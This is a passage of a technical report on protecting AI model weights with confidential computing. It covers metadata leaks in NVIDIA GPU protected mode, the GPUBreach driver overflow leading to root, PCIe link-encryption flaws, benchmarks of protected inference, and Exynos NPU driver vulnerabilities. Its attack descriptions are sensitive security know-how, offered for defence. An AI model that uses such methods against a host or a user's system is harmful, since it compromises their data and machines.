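
The weights are only part of what passes between the VM and the GPU. In an analysis presented at the 2026 MLSys conference, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University identified six separately protected data paths.

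The researchers tested one H100 attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server, using driver versions 550 and 570. Inside the VM, they modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record each message and the key that protected it. They also examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

The study found exposed metadata, such as the positions and lengths of messages, and exposed signals that the two sides use to coordinate. It found no unencrypted weights, but the researchers could not assess the CUDA path, which carries weights and prompts, because the software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

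### Commands to the GPU System Processor

The driver manages the GPU through remote procedure calls, which are requests for another processor to run a function and return the result. It writes a command into one queue in shared memory, and the GPU System Processor writes its reply into another.

Gu and colleagues intercepted all these calls. They took the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit and used them to identify the commands in their log. Then they dumped the queues from the hypervisor to see what the host could read.

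The commands, their parameters and the replies were encrypted, each with an authentication tag. But a table of 129 memory addresses, which shows where both queues are, was in plaintext. The queue headers, which contain pointers to the next message to read and the next position to write, were also in plaintext. Each message had a plaintext header with its sequence number, checksum and length. Most commands fit into one 4 KB slot, so a longer message can reveal its type with high accuracy.

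The host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that the host, without decrypting any commands, could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them, which would partly undermine the integrity of the work. They don't demonstrate a harmful result. If this path counts messages as the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered command should fail its tag check. An attacker might then be able to cause only a crash, but nobody outside NVIDIA has shown that this holds for every command.

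The proposed fix is to encrypt the metadata of both queues along with the messages.

### Small transfers that differ in time

In ordinary mode, the driver can write small amounts of data directly to GPU memory through an address window. Protected mode closes this window. Instead, the driver encrypts the data, places it in a staging buffer and sends the GPU System Processor a request to fetch it. To read from GPU memory, the driver requests a transfer in the opposite direction. The two directions use separate keys.

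The researchers logged all 4,394 such transfers over a VM's life (453 reads and 3,941 writes) and found no unencrypted data. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about as long as the remote procedure call itself, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the command queue could still tell large transfers from small ones.

This is a minor leak. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes, they would have carried only 18 MB, so the driver uses this path for housekeeping, not for loading large models. Their timing could still help an attacker work out what the VM is doing, especially when combined with the plaintext message headers.

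Gu and colleagues recommend making all these calls take the same time or adding random delays. Equal timing is safer because an attacker who observes the same operation 100 times can average out random delays, reducing the noise tenfold. Equal timing should add little overhead on this path because the path carries so little data.

### Fault reports

A memory fault occurs when a GPU program uses an invalid address or memory that it has already freed. The GPU logs the fault so that the driver can respond. In protected mode, this log is inside the compute protected region, where the driver can't read it directly.

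The researchers wrote a program that deliberately caused faults to see how fault reports leave the GPU. The GPU System Processor encrypts each report with a key reserved for that kind of fault and copies it to a buffer in shared memory. The driver checks the authentication tag before it decrypts the report and acts on it.

The host can see only the pointer that moves when the GPU adds a report. Gu and colleagues consider this low risk because faults are rare, and propose no specific change. Their judgement suits programs that copy all their data to the GPU in advance. A program that relies on the system to bring in data on first use could cause faults during normal operation, and the host could then follow its activity more closely.

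### Unified memory

Unified memory gives programs a single set of addresses for processor memory and GPU memory. A separate NVIDIA driver sends commands to the copy engines to move data between the two as programs need it and to update the GPU's page tables.

In ordinary mode, the driver writes each batch of commands to a buffer in shared memory and adds the buffer's address to a circular list. The GPU works through the list and increases a counter when it finishes each batch. A hostile host could rewrite any of this data, so NVIDIA moved most of it into the compute protected region. The driver then needed a secure way to put commands there.

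Gu and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's solution by recording which keys and engines the driver used at each stage. The driver first sends signed commands to the GPU's Secure Processor, SEC2, to set up 16 pairs of channels inside the compute protected region. In each pair, one channel launches work, and the other tracks progress and prepares the next launch.

When the driver has work for a copy engine, it encrypts the commands and puts them in shared memory. The launch channel contains a fixed instruction that decrypts the next launch program into protected memory. That program decrypts the actual commands and starts them on another copy engine. The completion signals come back encrypted. The researchers found no exposed secrets in this part.

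The setup through SEC2 is less well protected. Its commands are signed but unencrypted, which is reasonable because they contain no secrets. But the list of command buffers, the pointer to the latest entry and the completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed. The host could redirect SEC2 to a buffer that the host controls, although SEC2 should reject any command in it that lacks a valid signature. Gu and colleagues consider this exposure a leak and a possible partial loss of integrity, and recommend encrypting the exposed fields.

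### Erasing freed memory

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver has SEC2 overwrite it with zeros so that the next user can't recover the contents. The researchers intercepted the function that signs these commands and traced each request back to the part of the driver that made it.

The driver divides a large area into chunks and signs a separate command for each. SEC2 checks the signature, erases the chunk and signals that it has finished. After the last chunk, it also flushes the GPU's caches and sends a final signal.

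The signatures stop the host from changing these commands, but the host can read them and see when the VM frees memory. The completion signals are more worrying because they have no protection. A host could forge one to make the driver treat memory as erased when SEC2 hasn't erased it.

The leftover data would still be inside the compute protected region, so the host couldn't read it, but it might reach another program in the same VM. The wipe at GPU reset is separate and doesn't depend on the driver receiving such a signal. A forged signal is therefore a bigger concern for an owner who runs several customers' programs in one VM than for one who runs a single model.

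Gu and colleagues call for stronger protection of the whole channel. Newer drivers create a key for encrypting the commands but don't use it, so NVIDIA may already plan to encrypt them. SEC2's completion signals are harder to protect because SEC2 can't encrypt. But it can check signatures of the type used here, which involves computing them, so in principle it might be able to sign the signals instead. Whether its hardware and firmware allow this is not public.

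### The CUDA path

A model owner cares most about the CUDA path because it carries the weights. It also carries the GPU programs, their arguments and launch settings, and the command queues that start each transfer and calculation.

The researchers wrote a small test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and ran a calculation. They monitored the kernel-mode driver and replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a modified copy that recorded each call. They found that CUDA obtains two sets of keys from the kernel-mode driver, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, and encrypts data with OpenSSL.

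After CUDA has its keys, it does most of its work without the kernel-mode driver, so the researchers couldn't follow that work. They inferred that a secure design would have to encrypt weights and programs for the copy engines, send encrypted arguments and launch settings to a security engine, and either encrypt the command queues or keep them in protected memory. They label this as speculation and mark both confidentiality and integrity on this path as unknown.

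The encryption calls are good evidence that CUDA encrypts at least some of what it sends, but they don't rule out exposed queue pointers or signals like those on the other paths. Checking for these would require NVIDIA's source code or extensive reverse engineering.

### When a driver trusts what it reads

Exposed metadata is more dangerous if the driver acts on it without checking. Researchers have broken into confidential VMs through guest software that trusted the hypervisor. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes WeSee, an attack in which the hypervisor injects a forged version of the exception that a guest uses to request the hypervisor's help. This lets the attacker cause arbitrary behaviour in the VM. Heckler, which Shen and Qin also cite, uses ordinary interrupts in a similar way.

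Device drivers have had comparable flaws. *VIA* (2021) analysed the device interfaces of protected VMs and lists changes made to Linux as a result. One change makes the staging-buffer code check the size of a transfer, and another moves a network driver's internal records out of memory that the device can change.

NVIDIA's driver has the same weakness, and GPUBreach used it to get from the GPU to root access on the main machine. Lin and colleagues read the driver's source code and found dozens of places where it used data from the GPU without checking it, for example as the size of a copy or the position of an item in a list.

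The researchers exploited a flaw in how the driver handled the reply queue from the GPU System Processor. A reply can fill several slots, and a number in its header sets how many the driver copies into private kernel memory. The driver had reserved room for 16 slots but didn't check the number, so a larger one made it write past the end of the reserved space and over some pointers. The researchers used this to change 4 bytes of kernel memory at an address they chose, and then gave their own program root privileges.

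The attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The team also confirmed the driver part of the attack on a laptop GPU and an L4 data-centre GPU, where they simulated the bit flips because they couldn't produce real ones.

Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential mode on their attack as unknown, but the mode should block some variants. For instance, they found that the driver used more than a dozen values from fault reports without proper checks. In confidential mode, those reports carry authentication tags, so the host can't forge them.

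The reply queue is a more serious concern. Gu and colleagues found that the number of slots is in the plaintext header in protected mode too, and that the driver copies a reply to private memory before verifying it. If the size check is also missing in protected mode, a hostile host might be able to exploit the flaw without flipping any bits, because it can write to the queue directly. Neither team reports testing this. The host would also have to learn the guest kernel's memory layout, which memory encryption makes harder.

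If such an attack succeeded, the host would control the guest's kernel. It could read the weights and the KMS data key in private memory, derive the GPU session keys, and copy any data into shared pages. As with other changes to running software, the processor's attestation report would not reveal the takeover.

### What NVIDIA's security bulletins show

NVIDIA regularly fixes memory-safety flaws in its drivers. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that an update in May 2026 corrected 14 flaws, the worst rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The worst flaw was a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released and that an attacker may have refilled. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) lists code execution and higher privileges among the flaw's possible effects. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product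 Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, the affected software included the Linux driver for Tesla cards, NVIDIA's older name for its data-centre GPUs.

The same round of disclosures covered an error that lets an attacker write past the end of a memory area. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) lists 580.159.03 among the corrected versions and records no known exploitation at the time. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* describes a race condition in the Linux driver, a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two operations and could leak sensitive memory.

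These entries don't establish whether a hostile host could trigger the flaws through shared memory. If triggering them requires a program inside the VM, the flaws matter less to an owner who runs only audited code there. But the entries do show that the kinds of error that would let a host take over the driver still occur in it.

Some of NVIDIA's other fixes protect the host from its guests. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists a flaw that let a malicious guest attack the Virtual GPU Manager, the host software that divides a GPU among several VMs. Fixing that flaw protects the cloud company but doesn't help a guest under attack from its host.

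The October 2025 driver update did not stop GPUBreach. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists 580.95.05 as the corrected Linux version for that month, and this was the newest version on which Lin and colleagues confirmed their attack. They reported it to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer, the technique that caused the bit flips, but a new notice wouldn't add the missing checks to the driver.

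### Which remedies would help most

Checking every value from shared memory would do the most to prevent a takeover. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to a separate buffer and check it before use. If the driver instead checks a number in shared memory and later reads it again, the host can change it in between. The driver therefore has to copy the number to private memory once, then check and use only that copy. It also has to check a message's length before copying the message, since that copy went wrong in GPUBreach.

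Encrypting the metadata, as Gu and colleagues propose, would hide message types and make tampering harder. Authentication would be enough to stop tampering, and AES-GCM can authenticate unencrypted data through the value A in the tag formula. Queue pointers are hard to protect either way because both sides constantly read or update them, and each change would require a new tag and a new count. Encryption also wouldn't hide when the queues are active, so operations whose timing would reveal information would also need equal timing.

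A memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent many of the errors in the bulletins. It checks that a program stays within the memory it has reserved, and it rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it. An oversized message would cause an error instead of overwriting a pointer. But the code that reads shared memory would still need special care, because the language can't stop the host from changing that memory. It also wouldn't prevent a forged completion signal from misleading the driver. Rewriting such a large driver would take years, so the code that handles messages from the GPU is the sensible place to start.

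A smaller driver would have fewer places to attack. NVIDIA has already removed some functions in protected mode. According to its release notes, programs can't register their own memory for the GPU to use directly, import memory from outside CUDA, or let a network card exchange data directly with the GPU. The notes list sample programs that fail as a result, so the promise that existing software runs unchanged has exceptions. NVIDIA also moves some of the driver's work to the GPU System Processor. This shrinks the code in the guest's kernel, but the customer has to trust more closed-source firmware, and the driver has to exchange more messages with it.

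Publishing source code has helped outsiders find problems but hasn't fixed them. Lin and colleagues found dozens of unchecked values in code that anyone could read. Publishing the CUDA code would probably be the most useful next step, because it would let outsiders check the path that carries the weights.

The customer needs the host's help to update the processor's firmware, but can update the driver alone by building a new VM image and replacing the old measurement in the KMS policy.

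None of these changes would remove the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still sent all data through staging buffers as of driver version 590.

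## Encrypted links between chips and what they cost in speed

Staging buffers exist because the processor blocks every device from accessing a confidential VM's private memory. Two PCIe standards allow an exception for a device that has proved its identity. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a VM checks a device and admits it. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) uses hardware to encrypt the traffic between the processor and the device. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO, also called Trusted I/O.

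### How a VM admits a device

Intel (2025) sets out the procedure for TDX Connect:

1. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to open an SPDM session with the device. The device supplies its certificates and measurements, and the module sets up the keys for the encrypted link.
2. The hypervisor gives the VM the device as an ordinary, untrusted one. The guest sees that the device supports TDISP and asks the hypervisor to bind it.
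3. The device locks its configuration. If anyone changes a setting after this, the device goes into an error state in which it must not expose the VM's data.
4. The hypervisor passes the device's certificates, measurements and configuration report to the guest. The guest hashes them, and the TDX module compares the hashes with its own record, so the hypervisor can't alter them on the way.
5. If the guest trusts the device, it accepts the device's address ranges and its access to private memory.
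6. The TDX module tells the device to start.

The GPU can then access the VM's private memory by DMA. It marks each request as trusted and sends it over the encrypted link. The processor decrypts the request and looks up the address in tables that only the TDX module can change. These tables point to the same protected page tables that the VM uses, so the hypervisor can't redirect the GPU to a different page.

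The hypervisor still carries the setup messages and can disconnect the device at any time. Intel warns that the guest should confirm for itself that a device is disconnected before reusing the memory, because a device that is still connected could read the new contents.

SEV-TIO follows the same standards, but AMD manages the process with firmware on a coprocessor, while Intel uses software in a protected processor mode, according to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel. The coprocessor is AMD's Secure Processor, so SEV-TIO depends on the component that Mior and its predecessors attacked.

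### What the VM no longer has to trust

The encryption runs from the processor to the device, so any PCIe switches between them carry only ciphertext. The VM also no longer needs software to encrypt each block of weights before sending it. If NVIDIA moves its command queues into private memory, the host will no longer be able to read or change the message headers and queue pointers.

The VM still has to trust the driver, the GPU's firmware and the TDX module, which takes on more work. It also has to trust the GPU with more of its memory. A compromised GPU can reach only shared pages when staging buffers are used, but with TDISP it might read anything in the VM's private memory, including the KMS data key, unless the guest limits its access. The link encryption also doesn't protect against an interposer in a memory socket or hide the timing of transfers across the bus.

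### Processors that support it and systems that don't

Many of Intel's Xeon 6 processors have the hardware needed for TDX Connect. In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, Intel's AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready late in 2025. Microsoft committed to supporting TDX Connect in future Azure machines, and NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell.

Software support has taken longer. The *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c* shows that the Linux 6.19 changes included link encryption for SEV-TIO but only skeleton support for binding a device to a VM. In *PCI/TSM*, Xu (March 2026) proposed Intel link encryption for Linux 7.1 and described it as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices. Link encryption alone protects the bus against eavesdroppers but doesn't give a GPU access to private memory.

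In mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support needed to replace staging buffers was not yet shipping for their server, which had a Xeon 6 processor and eight B200 GPUs. All the GPU benchmarks below therefore measure performance with staging buffers.

### Three flaws in the PCIe encryption standard

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (December 2025) described three flaws in the IDE standard itself, so a manufacturer could follow the standard correctly and still build a vulnerable chip.

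A missing check lets an attacker reorder some encrypted PCIe packets without detection, so the receiver may use old data. The second flaw involves the tags that match replies to requests. If a request times out and its tag is reused for a new request, a late reply to the old one can reach the wrong recipient. The last flaw arises when a device moves from one VM to another, because leftover writes from the first VM may take effect in the second.

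AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw only 1.8 out of 10 for severity and lists the EPYC 9005 series as possibly affected. An attacker needs high privileges and local or physical access to the link, but a hostile host has both. CERT lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as unaffected. The standards body has drafted a correction, which manufacturers have to supply as firmware or new hardware. Few customers rely on IDE yet, so the flaws have probably done little harm.

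### Models that span several GPUs

The 140 GB model fits on one B200 but not on an 80 GB H100, so it has to be split across several H100s. A common method is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer and the GPUs combine their partial results repeatedly for each token. GPUs in one server exchange these results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. The results depend on the users' prompts, so the links need protection too.

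Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives one VM all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server, according to NVIDIA's release notes, so no other customer shares the links. NVIDIA says attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. However, someone who tapped a link could read the data on it. The draft SL5 standard would rule this out.

Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits for NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they work at close to the link's full speed. A user in the thread reports running eight B200s in one confidential VM with driver version 590.

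| GPUs | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | none |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | plain |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | up to 8 | encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | none |

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested how customers can share an eight-GPU B300 server. The host divides it into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The team ran two confidential VMs at once with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own pair. In a two-GPU VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB per second. The team also started VMs with four GPUs but didn't run a workload on them, and a software fault prevented a test with eight.

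The host's Fabric Manager software programs the switches, and the customer can't verify that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should stop a malicious Fabric Manager from reading the traffic, as long as it doesn't help distribute the keys. The Fabric Manager could still interrupt the traffic or observe its pattern. Yin and Wang want this software to run in a VM that customers can attest.

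### Traffic between servers

The largest models need several servers. A network card can normally read GPU memory directly, using a method called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this. The data instead goes from the GPU to the confidential VM, across the network to another VM, and then to the second GPU, passing through staging buffers at both ends.

Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 3 GB per second by this route, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. The VMs also have to encrypt the network traffic themselves. Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a standard way to do this.

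This is a particular problem for services that read prompts on one server and write answers on another, because the first server has to send its key-value (KV) cache, the intermediate results a model keeps for tokens it has already processed. At the cited speeds, a 1 GB cache takes 0.025 seconds to send without protection and 0.33 seconds with it, not counting any time for network encryption. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore direct transfers if both the GPU and the network card support it.

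### What the benchmarks found

NVIDIA advertises protected inference at up to 98% of normal speed, which is close to the best case in its table for a B300 server. The table covers 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput, measured in tokens produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two combinations lost 2% or less.

Yin and Wang measured much larger losses on the same type of GPU. Throughput fell by 13% to 27% for most of the models they served, although multiplication of two large matrices still ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

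*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on a Google Cloud machine, calculated as a percentage of the protected speed. As a percentage of normal speed, the measure used in the other studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
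|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, text generation | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, text generation | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once, modified software | under 1% |
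| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, no GPU | Llama2, 6 requests at once | 5.5–10.7% |

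Users may notice the delay more than the lost throughput. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B. The protected Qwen3 service reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second, compared with 1.01 for the unprotected one. A company that tests only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

Chrapek and colleagues also found that, for Llama2 7B with small batches, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor running TDX. The costs evened out at about 128 simultaneous requests. Processors are less suited to larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model running across two processors missed the team's target of 200 milliseconds per token, partly because data passing between the processors has to be encrypted.

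Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned inference. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. With 8-bit numbers, steps for the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data during training, and all of it crosses encrypted NVLink.

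### Why the figures differ so much

Protection barely slows arithmetic inside a GPU because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. When Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row without involving the processor, protection added 0.12% to the time. The slowdown comes from communication between chips, which running a language model requires at every step.

To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU many separate pieces of work. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to submit one normally and 15.7 microseconds in protected mode. If a step normally takes time t and needs n submissions that each take an extra time d, the share of throughput lost is

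loss = nd / (t + nd)

For a 9-billion-parameter model with eight simultaneous requests on one B200, t was 4.5 milliseconds. About 185 submissions at 12 extra microseconds each add roughly 2.3 milliseconds, so the formula gives a loss of about 34%. Measured throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, or 33%. If the same delay were added to a 45-millisecond step, the loss would be only 5%. This helps explain why the loss was much smaller in NVIDIA's test, which used a model more than 40 times larger.

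Protection slows a faster GPU by a larger percentage. If it reduces one GPU's speed by 10%, a GPU that computes three times as fast with the same communication delay would lose 25%. Yin and Wang saw a similar increase, from about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 to about 26% on a B300, although the two tests used different software versions.

Protected mode also makes the program wait while each step's tokens are copied to the processor, even if the code sets the copy to run in the background. Normally, the GPU starts the next step during that copy. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B, the wait lowered GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%. NVIDIA's benchmark used modified software that avoids the wait, which is another reason for its better results.

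When several GPUs share a model, the slowdown from encryption depends on how much data they exchange. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18% on B200s and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Processing a prompt creates far more traffic between GPUs than generating one token. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% loss of speed for 256-token answers but 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Repeated runs with the longer answers showed a loss closer to 3%.

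Reported delays for small transfers differ widely. Yin and Wang estimate a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per transfer to the GPU, while Asad and Grunseid found 3 to 6 microseconds of encryption setup. Yin and Wang inferred their figure from the timing of software in the VM, and their 32-byte copies from the GPU took 40 microseconds. The 330-microsecond figure probably includes other work, such as preparing new memory, so it is a poor basis for predicting the speed of other programs.

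### Loading 140 GB of weights

The measured transfer speeds show how long the 140 GB model would take to reach one GPU. On Yin and Wang's B300, an unprotected transfer ran at 55.48 GB per second:

140 / 55.48 = 2.5 seconds

In protected mode, one CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU) reached 11.26 GB per second:

140 / 11.26 = 12.4 seconds

| Route | Speed (GB/s) | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
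| B300, unprotected | 55.5 | 2.5 s |
| B300, protected, one context | 11.3 | 12.4 s |
| B300, protected, several processes | 34.2 | 4.1 s |
| B200, unprotected | 51.6 | 2.7 s |
| B200, protected, faster test | 10.2 | 13.7 s |
| B200, protected, slower test | 3.5 | 40 s |
| Between two protected B300s over NVLink | 510 | 0.3 s |

Asad and Grunseid don't explain why their two protected results differ by a factor of three. Even 40 seconds matters little to a service that then runs for weeks, but it matters more to one that often starts new servers or switches models.

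These times cover only the transfer to the GPU. The VM first has to decrypt the file. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for one processor core at 13.9 GB per second, so decryption takes about 10 seconds on one core, or less on several.

The loading program can take much longer than either step. With a standard loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 63 GB, onto a protected B300. Their own loader took 8.4 seconds. At the same rates, the 140 GB model would take more than ten minutes with the standard loader and about 18 seconds with theirs. Both times were measured in protected mode, so they don't show how much of the delay protection caused, although Yin and Wang call the difference a 34-fold slowdown from protection. Measuring that would require an unprotected run of the same loader.

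### Software remedies and their security

The most effective remedy for small, frequent submissions is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU work that the CPU can start with one command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, protection made steps take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Real serving programs usually record a step in several parts, so they gain less. Graphs don't weaken the protection and may strengthen it slightly, because the host can time fewer separate events.

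Batching small transfers into larger ones has the same advantage, as does keeping data on the GPU. The common program vLLM moves parts of the KV cache to processor memory when the GPU runs short of memory. Yin and Wang changed it to move only blocks that had appeared at least twice. This cut the data moved out from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000. However, the change could create a small leak. If users share a cache, the host might infer from a transfer that someone has repeated earlier text.

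Another remedy is to stop the program from waiting for copies. The simplest way is to turn off overlapping steps in vLLM's settings, since the overlap no longer helps in protected mode. For Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, this raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

A better but more complicated approach moves the wait to a separate thread, so the main program can prepare the next step. This is the main change behind Asad and Grunseid's slowdown of under 1% on one GPU. In Yin and Wang's table, their version closes about half the gap, raising throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. They say it closes up to 92% of the gap, but the table only shows it reaching 92% of normal speed. The extra thread runs inside the VM and sends nothing new outside it, so it shouldn't weaken security.

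Yin and Wang's fast loader opens several CUDA contexts because each can transfer data separately. Setting up and closing eight contexts took about 9 seconds, so the loader prepares them in advance and closes them in the background. The contexts all belong to the same VM, so the host gains no new access to the weights.

PipeLLM, a 2025 system by Yifan Tan and colleagues, predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it while the GPU is busy. Yin and Wang doubt that encryption is the main limit, because turning off the processor's widest encryption instructions slowed their transfers by only 3.4%. But Asad and Grunseid found that encryption used about 77% of a core during large transfers, so encrypting data early could still help with those.

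Encrypting data in advance creates a risk of nonce reuse. If PipeLLM predicts the wrong data, it is left with unneeded ciphertext made with a nonce that the GPU still expects. Reusing that nonce for the correct data would be unsafe if the host had access to both ciphertexts. A safe design has to keep unused ciphertext in private memory or never reuse its nonce.

NVIDIA's protected mode disables the usual timers for GPU programs to prevent timing leaks. Serving software needs a timer to find the fastest version of each calculation, so NVIDIA, like Asad and Grunseid, uses the GPU's global timer instead. This shows that a malicious program on the GPU can still time its own operations, although the host doesn't gain a new timer. The risk matters mainly to an owner who lets customers run their own GPU programs beside the model.

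## NPUs and other accelerators in servers and phones

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip, or part of one, built only to run neural networks. Phones use small ones for jobs such as improving photos, and data centres use large ones in place of GPUs. An NPU has fewer functions than a GPU, which should make it easier to protect. But a phone's NPU usually shares memory with the main processor, so it can't be protected the way NVIDIA protects its GPUs, by isolating the accelerator's own memory.

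### How an NPU differs from a GPU

An NPU mainly runs a fixed set of operations, such as matrix multiplication, whereas a GPU runs almost any program a developer writes for it. The NPU manufacturer's compiler turns a model into an ordered list of these operations. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU on a PCIe card with 32 GB of memory. The chip has 32 cores for neural-network operations and four general-purpose Arm cores. Another Arm core runs a small Linux system, which is part of the chip's firmware.

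Software on the host writes a list of tasks for the NPU. Each task contains the addresses of one operation's code, data and working space. The NPU's scheduler then sends the tasks to the cores in order.

A hostile host can misuse the NPU's task list even if it can't decrypt the weights. It could add a task that copies part of the weights into the model's output, or give the weights' address as the place to fetch the output from. A secure NPU therefore has to check its instructions as well as encrypt its data.

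### A model's path through a phone

Phones with Arm processors have a TEE called TrustZone, which divides the processor's work into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or another ordinary operating system and all the apps, while the secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs. The secure world can reserve up to eight blocks of memory, which a hardware filter stops the normal world from reading.

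Suppose an app contains a language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its developer has encrypted the 8 GB file, and only a trusted program in the secure world can get the key. A simple design would work like this:

1. The ordinary operating system reads the encrypted file from storage and passes it to the trusted program.
2. The trusted program decrypts the weights in secure memory, where the operating system can't read them.
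3. The NPU can't read them either, because phones normally assign it to the normal world, where apps use it. The trusted program therefore copies the decrypted weights into ordinary memory.
4. The NPU driver, which is part of the ordinary operating system, gives the NPU access to that memory and starts the job.

After the third step, anyone who controls the operating system or the NPU driver can copy the weights without needing the key that TrustZone protects.

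The developer could avoid the copy by running the model on the main processor inside the secure world, but this is slow. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt this way on a small computer with a Rockchip processor. The NPU processes prompts 12.5 times as fast.

Most developers don't face this choice yet. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found most mobile apps leave their models unprotected and the rest encrypt only the model file.

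### What an ordinary app could reach

An attacker may be able to take over a phone's operating system through the NPU driver. Android uses a set of rules called SELinux to limit which devices an app can open. Jhong, Ramdhan and Pan, of the security firm STAR Labs, point out in *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* that these rules let ordinary apps open the NPU driver directly on Samsung phones with the company's Exynos chips. The researchers found 13 flaws in Exynos software in a month, ten of them in the NPU driver.

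Several of the flaws were simple mistakes in handling lists. In one, the driver reserved space for a list and later accepted a larger size from the app without reserving more space. In others, it freed the same memory twice. The researchers used two of the flaws to read and write kernel memory, and their slides describe turning off SELinux and getting a root shell.

| Flaw | Exynos chips affected | What an app could gain |
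|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23095 | 1280, 1380, 1480, 2200, 2400 | higher privileges |
| CVE-2025-23099 | 1480, 2400 | reading and writing kernel memory |
| CVE-2025-23101 | 1380 | a root shell |
| CVE-2025-62815 | 1380, 1480, 1580, 2400, 2500 | a crash |

STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-23095) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Double Free Leading to Privilege Escalation* rates the first flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. STAR Labs gives the second flaw the same score and tested both on a Galaxy S24+. The last flaw in the table became public in March 2026. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-62815* (2026) rated it 5.5 and listed no patch at the time.

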